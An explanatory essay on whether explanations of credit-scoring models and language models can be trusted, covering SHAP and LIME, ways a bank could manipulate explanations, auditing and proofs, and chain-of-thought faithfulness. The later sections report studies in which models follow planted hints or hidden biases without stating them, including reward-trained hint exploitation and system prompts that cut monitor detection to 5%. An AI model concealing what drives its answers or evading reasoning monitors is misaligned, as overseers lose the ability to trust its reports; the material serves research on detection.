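Explanations of a neural network's internal steps can also be unfaithful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features of a network, strengthened or weakened each one, and compared the real effects with SHAP's values. For importance, the two had a correlation of 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a more complex one. On direction (whether a feature pushes the answer up or down), SHAP did no better than chance, while the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41.

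### When explanation methods disagree

Someone who doesn't trust one explanation method can try others, but the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

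Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to define six measures of agreement. Suppose LIME ranks address, debts and income as the top three reasons for a refusal, and SHAP ranks address, income and age. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only address has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Stricter measures also require each input to push the score in the same direction in both explanations.

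"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs instead of seven. For news articles, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

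Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Participants preferred SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A bank's staff could easily choose explanations in the same way, without considering which question the applicant needs answered.

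*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. That may be useful if it makes the model simpler, but agreement alone isn't evidence of fidelity, because two methods can make the same mistake. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For example, the values 1 and 0 differ from the values ½ and ½ on *x*₂, but each pair correctly answers a different question.

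### What SHAP values cannot tell the applicant

The applicant wants to know whether staying longer at her address would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many kinds of model, nobody can reliably infer the answer from her SHAP values.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input. SHAP is complete, which means that its values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. With one input, that input gets the whole difference. Suppose two banks score people only by their time at an address:

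| Time at address | Share of applicants | Score at bank A | Score at bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1/6 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 to 3 years | 1/6 | 8% | 20% |
| Over 3 years | 4/6 | 8% | 5% |

The average is 9% at both banks, so in both explanations her four months at the address added five points. If she reapplies after a year, her score falls to 8% at bank A but rises to 20% at bank B.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP qualifies, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's slopes along a line from a reference point to the real input. Suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as a score that rises with an input and one that falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct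 answers for each kind, whichever model of that kind the user faces. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this last condition. The bank's trees produce flat steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them, but the two banks in the table show that steps allow the same confusion.

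The theorem also concerns the worst case, and explanations might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and used the explanations to predict the effect of small changes. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

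Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values are meant to divide the score fairly, not to predict changes in it. Chen and colleagues had already argued, against earlier critics, that each version is meaningful when it is used to answer the right question. This defence works for a bank that only has to list the factors it scored, but not for one whose letter implies that the applicant should pay off her debts. The theorem limits what a reader can infer from one family of methods, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they interpret it as proof that methods must disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that slopes are reliable for very small changes and that most methods are correct for linear models.

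They propose testing the model directly. For ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90% of cases where a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. That guarantee assumes that the score can't jump, but the scores of tree models do, though only at cut-off points that the expert can read from the file. If the trees use 200 cut-offs for time at the address, he can run the model once between each neighbouring pair and once beyond each end. These 201 runs show exactly how the score depends on time at the address when everything else stays the same. Testing two such inputs together would take about 40,000 runs, and every further input multiplies the number again.

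### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard, instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that any simpler account of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful account would be the model itself. The inventors of the explanation methods largely agree. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

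Rudin maintains that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on tables of meaningful inputs. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use. Lundberg and Lee, and also Krishna and colleagues, say that complex models are often more accurate, but they offer this as background and don't measure it. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks they trained on tables had learned quite simple patterns, which fits Rudin's claim. Older comparisons leave out newer systems such as TabPFN-3, a 2026 model pretrained on many artificial tables.

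A bank would still need to compare the two models on its own loans. It can train a scorecard and the trees on the same past loans, then test both on loans left out of the training. If using the scorecard leads to one more default per 1,000 loans, a bank that makes 60,000 loans a year can expect 60 more defaults and weigh their cost against the benefit of letters it can defend. The comparison leaves out people the bank refused, because it doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

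A scorecard removes the need to estimate what the model did, but the verifier still has to confirm, with a hash and a re-run, that the bank used this scorecard, and check that the language model read the payslip correctly. He also has to check that people can follow the scorecard. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds of inputs, even if every weight is visible.

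The bank also has to choose which reasons to give in the denial letter. Suppose its scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for her address and 20 for her debts. Applicants who just passed average 30 and 25, so compared with them she falls short by 20 points on address and 5 on debts. All applicants together average 24 and 38, so compared with them she falls short by 14 and 18. The commentary to Regulation B accepts either comparison, but the first makes her address the main reason and the second makes it her debts. The bank should therefore choose the comparison group in advance and record it with the model.

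## Detecting and preventing manipulated explanations

A bank that has recorded its comparison group in advance can't later switch to one that gives a more convenient reason, though it may well want to. So far, the letter in file 48,213 has been wrong through carelessness, but suppose the bank knew that its decision was based on a short time at the address. Many people who have lived at their address for only a few months have recently arrived from abroad, so a letter giving that reason could lead to a discrimination claim.

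Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish adversarial situations from cooperative ones. A developer who uses SHAP to find errors in her own model gains nothing by fooling herself, but a bank that expects a lawsuit has no incentive to reveal how its model works. Bordt and colleagues argue that most situations in which people demand explanations are adversarial.

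The bank could explain a different model from the one that made the decision, disguise its model so that explanation software gives misleading results, choose settings that produce a convenient explanation, or publish a harmless-looking substitute for the whole model.

### Explaining a different model

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that gives false reasons for its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour and blames his shoes. They show how a company can generate such false explanations automatically when its model is a decision tree.

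In the loan case, the bank would first compute the real score of 14%. It would then copy its trees, delete every question about the address, and at each deleted question keep only the branch that this applicant took. The copy still gives her 14% because she follows the same branches, but it no longer uses her address. If the bank runs SHAP on the copy, the address correctly gets a contribution of zero. An applicant with three years at her address would get a different copy.

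Many suitable substitutes exist. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, for a yes-or-no decision about any one person, half of all models that ignore the forbidden inputs give the same answer as the real model.

This works only while the bank runs the explanation software itself. A regulator who can send applications to the real model and run their own copy of LIME would get an explanation of that model.

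### Disguising the model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found a way to deceive that regulator too. Many of the artificial applicants that LIME and SHAP score look odd, such as a 34-year-old who has held her job for 31 years. The bank can train a detector to recognise such cases and deploy the combined model

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real application, and ψ(*x*) otherwise.

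Here *f* is the model the bank wants to use, and ψ is a harmless one that might use only debts. Real applicants get decisions from *f*, while LIME and SHAP mostly get outputs from ψ.

Slack and colleagues tested this with models that based their decisions only on race or gender. Their detector was an ordinary random forest of 100 trees, trained on a mixture of real and altered records. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive input from first place in the explanation when ψ used a single harmless feature.

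| Data | Sensitive input | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Real cases where the model disguised from SHAP still agreed with *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows a drawback for the attacker. In German Credit, the detector used against SHAP mistook enough real people for artificial ones to change the decision for a fifth of real people. The model disguised from LIME always agreed with *f*. SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ combined two features. Its contributions have to add up to the score, so it spread them over several inputs, and the attack's success rate fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime.

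The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of values for LIME's σ setting, and the attack on SHAP still worked after changes to SHAP's comparison sample. But a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so auditors have good reason not to announce which method they will use.

The attack depends on a detector that tells artificial applicants from real ones. A detector with an F1 score above about 0.8 was enough to fool LIME. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, where 1 is perfect. Against SHAP, the attack began to work at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely. A defence can therefore try to make the artificial applicants more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack and publishes its code. An auditor who has the bank's program can look for the detector directly, unless the bank has trained the same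 behaviour into the model's weights.

### Choosing the most convenient explanation

The bank can also leave the model unchanged and run a respectable explanation method correctly, but choose settings that suit the bank. In the earlier LIME example, a bank that wanted to hide the address would choose a σ of 12 months rather than 36.

The bank can also choose the random seed. If LIME ranks the address first in 95% of runs, running it 100 times with different seeds should produce about five explanations that rank another reason first, and the bank needs to log only one of them.

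With SHAP, the bank can choose the background, which is the sample of people with whom the software compares the applicant. Suppose a short time at an address adds seven percentage points to anyone's score, and the other inputs have separate effects:

- If 20% of the background sample have a short stay, the average effect is 1.4 points, and the address contributes 7 − 1.4 = 5.6 points to her score.
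- If 80% of the sample have a short stay, the average effect is 5.6 points, and the address contributes only 1.4.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji et al., 2022) shows how to manipulate fairness audits that use SHAP to explain why two groups receive different outcomes. The attack leaves the model intact and biases only the selection of background cases. A very lopsided sample would be easy to spot, but this subtler attack reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive feature without being detected. Auditors can prevent it by drawing the background sample themselves from the complete log.

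Counterfactuals give the bank even more freedom to choose its explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been twice as high. This may be true, but it hides the fact that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset.

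Finally, the bank can choose a model for its explanations. On a set of diabetes data, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP gave different explanations even for a patient on whom the two models agreed. A bank could train 50 credit models of similar accuracy and deploy the one with the least embarrassing explanations. Each of those explanations could be faithful to the deployed model, so a fidelity test would not detect the selection.

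### Publishing a fair-looking substitute

Sometimes a group of rejected applicants complains, and the bank has to explain its general policy. It could present a short list of rules as a summary of its trees. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company can search for a summary that is much fairer than the model it supposedly describes. They coined "fairwashing" to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

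Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length.

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the real model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A larger β puts more emphasis on looking fair, and λ penalises long lists. The program produces many candidates, here 50 per run, and the company picks one.

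For the group complaints, Aïvodji and colleagues chose the most faithful list among those at most half as unfair as the real model, which was a random forest:

| Data | Unfairness of the real model | Unfairness of the rule list | Agreement with the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Even when an explanation agrees with a model on 91% of decisions, the other 9% may contain all the discrimination. Suppose 50 recent arrivals and 50 long-term residents apply for loans, and the bank's trees refuse 20 of the arrivals and 12 of the residents. A rule list that approves eight of those 20 arrivals and otherwise copies the trees would refuse 12 people in each group. It would appear fair while agreeing with the trees on 92 of the 100 decisions. An auditor should therefore check which applicants the two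 disagree on, as well as how many.

Individual complaints were even easier to answer. On Adult Income, a dataset used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction and for whom the predictions given to similar people were measurably unfair. With β at 0.9, the program found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same outcome and was completely fair among the people similar to her.

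In the 2019 experiments, the rule lists fitted slightly less well on people outside the complaining group, which suggested that new complainants might expose them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) reported in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can also justify later unfair decisions and carry over from one model to another. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice, and proposed measuring the risk beforehand by calculating how much unfairness varies among all the summaries that fit a model well. A regulator could use that range to judge whether high agreement with the trees is evidence of fairness.

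### What outsiders can detect

The applicant in file 48,213 sees one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, without access to the model, she cannot tell from these whether the bank explained the model that made the decision or a substitute. Their proof assumes that the explanation fits both her data and the decision, because any such explanation could have come from an honest model.

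More queries can expose the bank if they find two applicants who are identical except for the address but get different decisions, because no model that ignores the address could have produced both. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They measured how common such pairs are by training 30 neural networks on the German Credit dataset and swapping sensitive values between real people. Swapping a single feature changed between 0.27% (sex and marital status) and 2.27% (foreign nationality) of decisions, and swapping all four sensitive features changed 4.25%.

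If each pair has an independent 4.25% chance of exposing the bank, the chance that *n* pairs all fail to expose it is 0.9575ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 107 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan say 99% confidence requires 160 pairs, but by this calculation 160 pairs give 99.9%. For sex and marital status alone, 99% confidence requires about 1,700 pairs.

An auditor could send that many queries, but an applicant could not, and the bank can block people who try. Finding no incoherent pair also doesn't prove the bank is honest. The bank might recognise made-up applications and route them to a harmless model, as in Slack and colleagues' attack.

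Rejected applicants could instead pool the letters they have already received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much an auditor can learn this way. It treats an explanation as a simple rule with a region where the rule should hold. For example, the bank might claim it refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of income and who have been in their job for less than two years. The auditor looks for other applicants in that region and counts how often the bank's decision differs from the rule. He wants to estimate what share of the bank's explanations are wrong at least a fraction γ of the time, where γ might be 10%.

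He can do this only if enough applicants fall in each region. Let λ be the share of all applicants in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of decisions an auditor needs can grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, whatever method he uses. With less data, there are models and explanations for which he gets a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that always works with roughly

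1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions, apart from constants and logarithms, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors he tolerates in the threshold γ and in the final share. If the smallest region covers one applicant in 1,000 and both γ and ε₁ are 10%, the second term alone comes to 10 million, or a century of the bank's applications.

Regions shrink quickly as explanations become more detailed. Suppose half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others. With ten conditions, about 98 of the year's 100,000 applicants fall in the region. With 20, the auditor can expect to find nobody except the person who received the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also construct a simple dataset on which any straight-line explanation of certain points is either wrong at least a sixth of the time or applies to at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is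 less than a billionth of the data.

The limit is weaker for short rules about a few fields, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider auditable. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP because SHAP values don't come with a region. They stress that passing this audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since a locally accurate rule can still mislead.

Their result assumes that the auditor receives a random sample of applicants and cannot choose whom the model scores. They expect that access to the model could remove this obstacle, but leave open how much access is enough. An expert with the bank's decision trees can invent 1,000 applicants inside one region and score them on his own computer. He needs the actual model file, because a bank that only answers his queries could be using a disguised model.

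Bordt and colleagues' objection holds even with full access to the model. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so even an expert who has read every tree cannot prove that one reasonable ranking of the inputs is the right one. The expert can still refute specific claims, such as the suggestion in file 48,213 that paying off debts would have secured the loan. Bordt and colleagues recommend testing decisions directly instead of explanations. They see no alternative to forbidding opaque models for uses where society is unwilling to give the operator any discretion. A regulator could also reduce the bank's discretion by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group.

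### Proving that the bank followed the method

Prescribing a method helps only if somebody can check that the bank used it, and the bank may refuse to hand over its model. ExpProof, the system that Yadav and colleagues built for LIME, is designed for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Before any application arrives, the bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and LIME's settings are either public or covered by a commitment.
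2. The applicant sends a random number of her own with the application. The program adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key for a hash function, whose outputs determine LIME's artificial copies. The bank fixed its number before it saw hers, and she never sees the bank's, so neither can steer the copies.
3. The bank's model scores the application and every copy, and the bank proves that each prediction came from the committed weights.
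4. The bank fits LIME's simple model to these predictions and proves that the fit is close to the best possible.
5. It proves that the reasons it reports are the inputs with the largest weights in the simple model.

Proving the whole search for the best fit in step 4 would be slow, so ExpProof checks the result through a duality gap instead. The sum that LIME minimises can be used to derive a second formula, whose value never exceeds the smallest possible sum. If the gap between the bank's sum and that value is small, the bank's sum must also be close to the smallest possible one.

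Suppose the simple model has one weight *w*, which belongs to the address, and LIME has to minimise

½(*w* − 3)² + |*w*|.

The second formula is −½*v*² − 3*v*, for any *v* between −1 and 1. At *v* = −1 it equals 2.5, so no choice of *w* can bring the sum below 2.5. If the bank reports *w* = 2, the sum is ½ + 2 = 2.5, so the gap is zero and the verifier accepts. If the bank reports *w* = 0 to hide the address, the sum is 4.5. No permitted *v* raises the lower limit above 2.5, so the gap is at least 2 and the proof fails. The verifier needs only the two values, not the search that led to *w*. In practice, ExpProof allows a small gap because proof systems round numbers.

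Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs and 300 artificial copies for each explanation. The neural networks had just two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. For the neural networks, proving an explanation with any version of standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes and verifying it took at most 0.12 seconds, with proofs of up to 13 kilobytes. The table shows the version that Yadav and colleagues consider most practical.

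| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

BorderLIME addresses a weakness of LIME on yes-or-no decisions. If a refused applicant is far from the cut-off, the model also refuses all the slightly altered copies of the application, so LIME has no differing decisions to compare. BorderLIME changes the application in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the closest point at which that happens. Its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's in the tests.

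At two minutes each, proofs for all 100,000 decisions would take one server 140 days, but the bank needs to prove only the explanations that people contest. The larger uncertainty comes from the size of its model, which has at least 50 times as many trees as the forests in the tests.

### What a proved explanation leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. If the bank commits to a σ of 12 months, it can produce a valid proof for an explanation that hides the address. The proof can also be valid when the committed model is unfair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company can train a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations. To prevent that, the company would also have to prove that it trained the model in an agreed way.

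| Manipulation | Does ExpProof prevent it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a different model | Yes, because one commitment covers both the decision and the explanation | Incoherent pairs, or a re-run by an expert with the model |
| Disguising the model | Only in part: a separate detector would be visible in the public architecture, but one trained into the weights would not | Inspection of the model, or a proof of training |
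| Trying many seeds | Yes, if the applicant's random number really comes from her side | A seed fixed by the receipt number |
| Choosing convenient settings | No, it only stops the bank from changing them later | A regulator or auditor who sets them |
| Publishing a fair-looking substitute | Only if people refuse any explanation that comes without a proof | A check of which applicants the substitute gets wrong |

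Other methods of explanation need different proofs. For SHAP, *Verified SHAP* (2026) introduces an algorithm that computes exact values for neural networks, or guaranteed upper and lower limits if the user stops it early. Earlier exact methods could handle only much smaller problems. With exact values, the bank can't choose a random sample that produces the explanation it wants, and an auditor can measure the error in the usual estimates. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the algorithm doesn't hide the model, and exact values still depend on the background sample.

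The truth of a counterfactual is easier to prove. To show that the applicant would have got the loan after three years at her address, the bank needs only an ordinary proof that the committed model gives the altered application a score below 8%. Proving that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, because the proof must cover every possible application closer to hers than the altered one. Without that second proof, the bank can still choose whichever true counterfactual it prefers.

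Even when the reasons for a decision have been proved, the applicant reads a letter rather than a list of weights. If a language model writes the letter from those reasons, it may still wrongly cite her debts, so the bank would do better to insert the reasons into a fixed template.

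## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons drove its answer

In file 48,213, the decision trees made the decision, so the language model's text could not show why the bank refused. When a language model makes the judgement itself, its text may be the only record of the reasons.

Suppose the bank uses the language model to recommend decisions on borderline applications. File 48,214, the next in the log, scores 9.3% and goes to a reviewer. The language model reads the documents, writes a page of reasoning and recommends refusal, and the reviewer agrees. The reason given is that repayments of 1,080 euros a month take up 45% of the applicant's monthly income of 2,400 euros, above the lending policy's limit of 40%. An expert working for the applicant wants to know whether this is why the model recommended refusal.

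### Three texts that may be in the log

The bank could be storing any of three texts under the label "model reasoning".

The chain of thought is the text the model writes before its answer. The model uses this text as input while it writes the rest, so the text can influence the answer.

A provider may instead return a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave out doubts and changes of direction in the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

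The bank can also ask for reasons after the model makes a recommendation, but an explanation written then can't have influenced the recommendation. If the bank asks a month later and doesn't include the chain of thought, the model has only the file and its own answer to work from.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can log its whole chain of thought, and some hosting services return it too. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used such a service to collect the reasoning of 12 open-weight models. Companies that keep their weights secret usually reveal less, and by late 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally returned only summaries of their newest models' reasoning. These policies vary between models and change often, so the bank should log whether it received the full reasoning or a summary. Any provider's model can give reasons when asked after it has answered, because those reasons are ordinary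 output.

How often a test finds signs that a hint was used depends heavily on whether it searches the model's chain of thought or its final answer. Young planted hints in exam questions and, when a model followed a hint, searched both texts for related keywords. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, a bank that logs only the answers loses most of this evidence.

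### Adding a hint

The expert can test the chain of thought by planting an influence himself:

1. He sends file 48,214 to the model unchanged, and the model recommends refusal.
2. He sends it again with one more sentence, "A senior underwriter believes this application should be approved."
3. If the model now recommends approval, he counts the hint as an influence.
4. He checks whether the new chain of thought mentions the underwriter. If it discusses only income and debts, it has left out something that changed the answer.

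If adding a hint doesn't change the model's recommendation, the tester learns nothing about whether its explanation is faithful. If the model follows the hint and mentions it, the tester knows that the explanation can reveal this kind of influence, but not whether it also reveals influences that nobody planted.

Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added suggestions from supposed experts to prompts and put misleading patterns in the example answers. The models followed these cues without mentioning them. Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did.

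Anthropic's 2025 study, which put six types of hint in multiple-choice questions, found that models usually did not mention the hints that had changed their answers. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought in these cases relied on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did overall, with rates by model ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active per token explained little of this variation.

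These rates depend heavily on who does the judging. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models:

| Hint | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
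| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint ranks second from the bottom in one column and first in the other. Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as mentioning the hint. A chain of thought may name the professor, dismiss his opinion and then arrive at his answer. A keyword search counts that as a mention, but a judge who looks for reliance on the hint may not.

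DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young says the likely reasons are blunter hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of a mention, so the two figures don't show that the model improved. Young also ran each version of a question only once, at temperature 0. That setting doesn't guarantee the same answer twice, as the answers about Richard Feynman showed, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches.

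The test can also be too easy if the model is told to conceal the hint, because that instruction apparently leaves more traces in the chain of thought than a casual aside does. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan (2026) delivered the same nudge either as an instruction to act on it and conceal it or as a casual aside. The aside still changed the models' behaviour, but in two of four settings a reader of the chain of thought detected its influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often than with the instruction.

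Duzan then added system prompts like those a developer might write to keep irrelevant matters from biasing a model. Detection fell to as low as 5%, and the nudge still influenced the model's answers. A bank that instructs its model to "consider only financial information" could likewise get reasoning that discusses only finances and recommendations that still depend on something else.

### Changing facts in the file

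Real applications contain no planted professors, but they do contain facts that shouldn't count. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for such facts without being told which ones to try. For loans, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests facts that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing.
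2. For each fact, a language model writes two versions of an application that should differ only in that fact.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The program collects the pairs with different decisions. It tests whether they lean in one direction, and checks how often the reasoning cites the fact as a consideration.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran this test on seven models with 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points,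 usually without citing gender.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 360 of the 2,500 pairs get different decisions, 226 in favour of the minority applicant and 134 against. The difference is 92, or 3.7% of all pairs. If religion had no effect, each of the 360 would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference would typically be about √360, or 19. A difference of 92 is almost five times that, so chance is a very poor explanation. But the 134 decisions that went against the minority applicant show how often decisions change for other reasons. The test can therefore prove that religion influenced the model's decisions overall without proving that it influenced the decision on any particular applicant.

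The researchers also tested the program on a model they had secretly instructed to favour certain facts, and the program found 85% of these biases. When the model stated its bias openly, the program never reported it as hidden. The program's main weakness is that the language model editing one fact may also change another. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate facts for this reason, and some faulty pairs probably remained.

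The loan results also give reason to be less optimistic about reasoning models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the same number of unmentioned biases as a comparable model without reasoning training.

The expert can also test the stated reasons by altering files. The reasoning in file 48,214 cites debts, so he lowers the repayments from 1,080 euros to 600, which is 25% of income. If the model still recommends refusal, the debts alone did not decide the case, though they may have contributed along with something else. If it now recommends approval, the debts did matter. The stated reasoning may still be incomplete, because a model that weighs debts more harshly for one religion than another could pass the same test.

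### Changing the reasoning

All these tests alter what the model reads. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), altered the chain of thought instead, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On file 48,214, the expert could make three changes:

- He cuts the reasoning off after the income figure and makes the model answer at once. If it still recommends refusal, it didn't need the rest.
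- He changes "1,080" to "600" and "45%" to "25%" in the reasoning, leaves the file alone, and lets the model continue. If it still recommends refusal, either it ignored the calculation or it noticed the mistake and went back to the file.
- He rewrites the reasoning in other words with the same meaning. If the recommendation changes, something in the original wording mattered besides its meaning.

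Young reports that the influence of the reasoning on the answer varied considerably from task to task, so a good result on arithmetic is weak evidence about credit recommendations. Even if a recommendation changes to match every edit to the reasoning, the test shows only that the model uses the written reasoning, and the model may also use facts missing from it.

Some chains of thought play little part in producing the model's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activations and found that the answer was determined early, but the models continued to produce reasoning.

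### Predicting answers to other files

Hint tests lose their value as models improve, because hints stop changing a good model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases, as it should if the explanation is faithful.

They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real records about health, income and employment, with at most two differences in each pair. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

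gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right on 70 of 100 altered loan files without the explanation and on 79 with it. The explanation has reduced their mistakes by 30%, from 30 to 21.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

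An explanation can be useful without drawing on knowledge of the model's own workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gains fell by only two to four percentage points. They take this difference as evidence that models know something about themselves. It also means an outsider who saw only the question and answer could supply about nine tenths of the benefit. A bank could therefore score well on this test with letters that contain only sensible guesses.

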